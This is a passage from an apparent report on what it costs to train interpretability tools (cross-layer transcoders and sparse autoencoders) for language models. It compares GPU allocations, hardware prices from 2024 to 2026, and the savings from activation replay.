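Training a CLT on an 8-billion-parameter model is harder to schedule, even though the 4,900 GPU hours would fit within an ACCESS Discover or UK Gateway award. The Qwen3-8B run used 128 GPUs at once for 39 hours. That many GPUs would be 28% of DeltaAI's H100s, but only 2% of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs. With fewer GPUs, training would take longer and the CLT would have less memory. Training also depends on a fast network between machines. Published PLTs, which are available for models as large as Gemma 3 27B, are more practical for most circuit studies.

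#### Tens of thousands of dollars and above

A few public allocations include enough GPU hours to train the CLT on Kimi K2. The biggest AI Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU hours, is nearly four times the estimated requirement at 50% efficiency. But the training needs about 1,400 H100s at once for 11 days, equivalent to a quarter of Isambard-AI. Very few academic projects could expect to get that many GPUs at once, and a failed run would be hard to repeat. Large suites and CLTs are therefore better suited to companies or national consortia that release the results.

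Small groups can still do influential work without this hardware. In the study of conference papers, the fifth of papers with the most GPU power had 84% to 90% of reported capacity between 2020 and 2023, but only 27% to 32% of citations. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers published in 2024, found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power. Skilled people are also likely to be scarcer than computing power in circuit tracing, where staff time costs far more than the graphs.

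### What became cheaper between 2024 and 2026

Labelling has hardly changed in price: a million labels from GPT-4o mini cost about $160 in 2024 and about $180 in 2026.

Pricing the same training job under both sets of conditions separates the effect of cheaper hardware from that of better methods. The example job is to train an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B on 1.28 billion tokens. At 50% efficiency, running the model takes 11.4 H100 hours and training the SAE takes 4.6.

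In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s on Amazon's cloud for five years at about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU hour. It is better to store 160 million activations and replay each one eight times, as in the 2026 experiments on this model, because this reduces the time spent running the model from 11.4 hours to 1.4.

| | A100 at the 2024 price | H100 in November 2026 |
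|---|---|---|
| New activations for every token | $96 | $47 |
| 160 million activations, replayed eight times | $36 | $18 |

By this estimate, newer hardware halves the cost, and replay cuts the remaining cost by a factor of 2.7. Storing the activations on disk adds less than $1 per day. Newer hardware may save more on a short job, because the 2024 price required a five-year commitment.

The saving comes from using a faster chip rather than from lower prices for the same one. An H100 does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as an A100 for 1.6 times the price. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) lists A100 rentals at $1.07 to $2.33 per hour in April 2026, a range that includes the 2024 price.

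Many universities can't benefit from the newer chips yet. A100s were still the most common GPUs in the 2025 conference papers, and a group that owns them can save only by using better methods or running the GPUs more efficiently. Khandelwal and colleagues made training small language models 4.3 times as fast on average by tuning the software settings. Training one 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s took 18 days instead of 41. They didn't test dictionaries, but the CLT-Forge run used only about 7% of its GPUs' peak speed, so similar tuning could make it much faster too.
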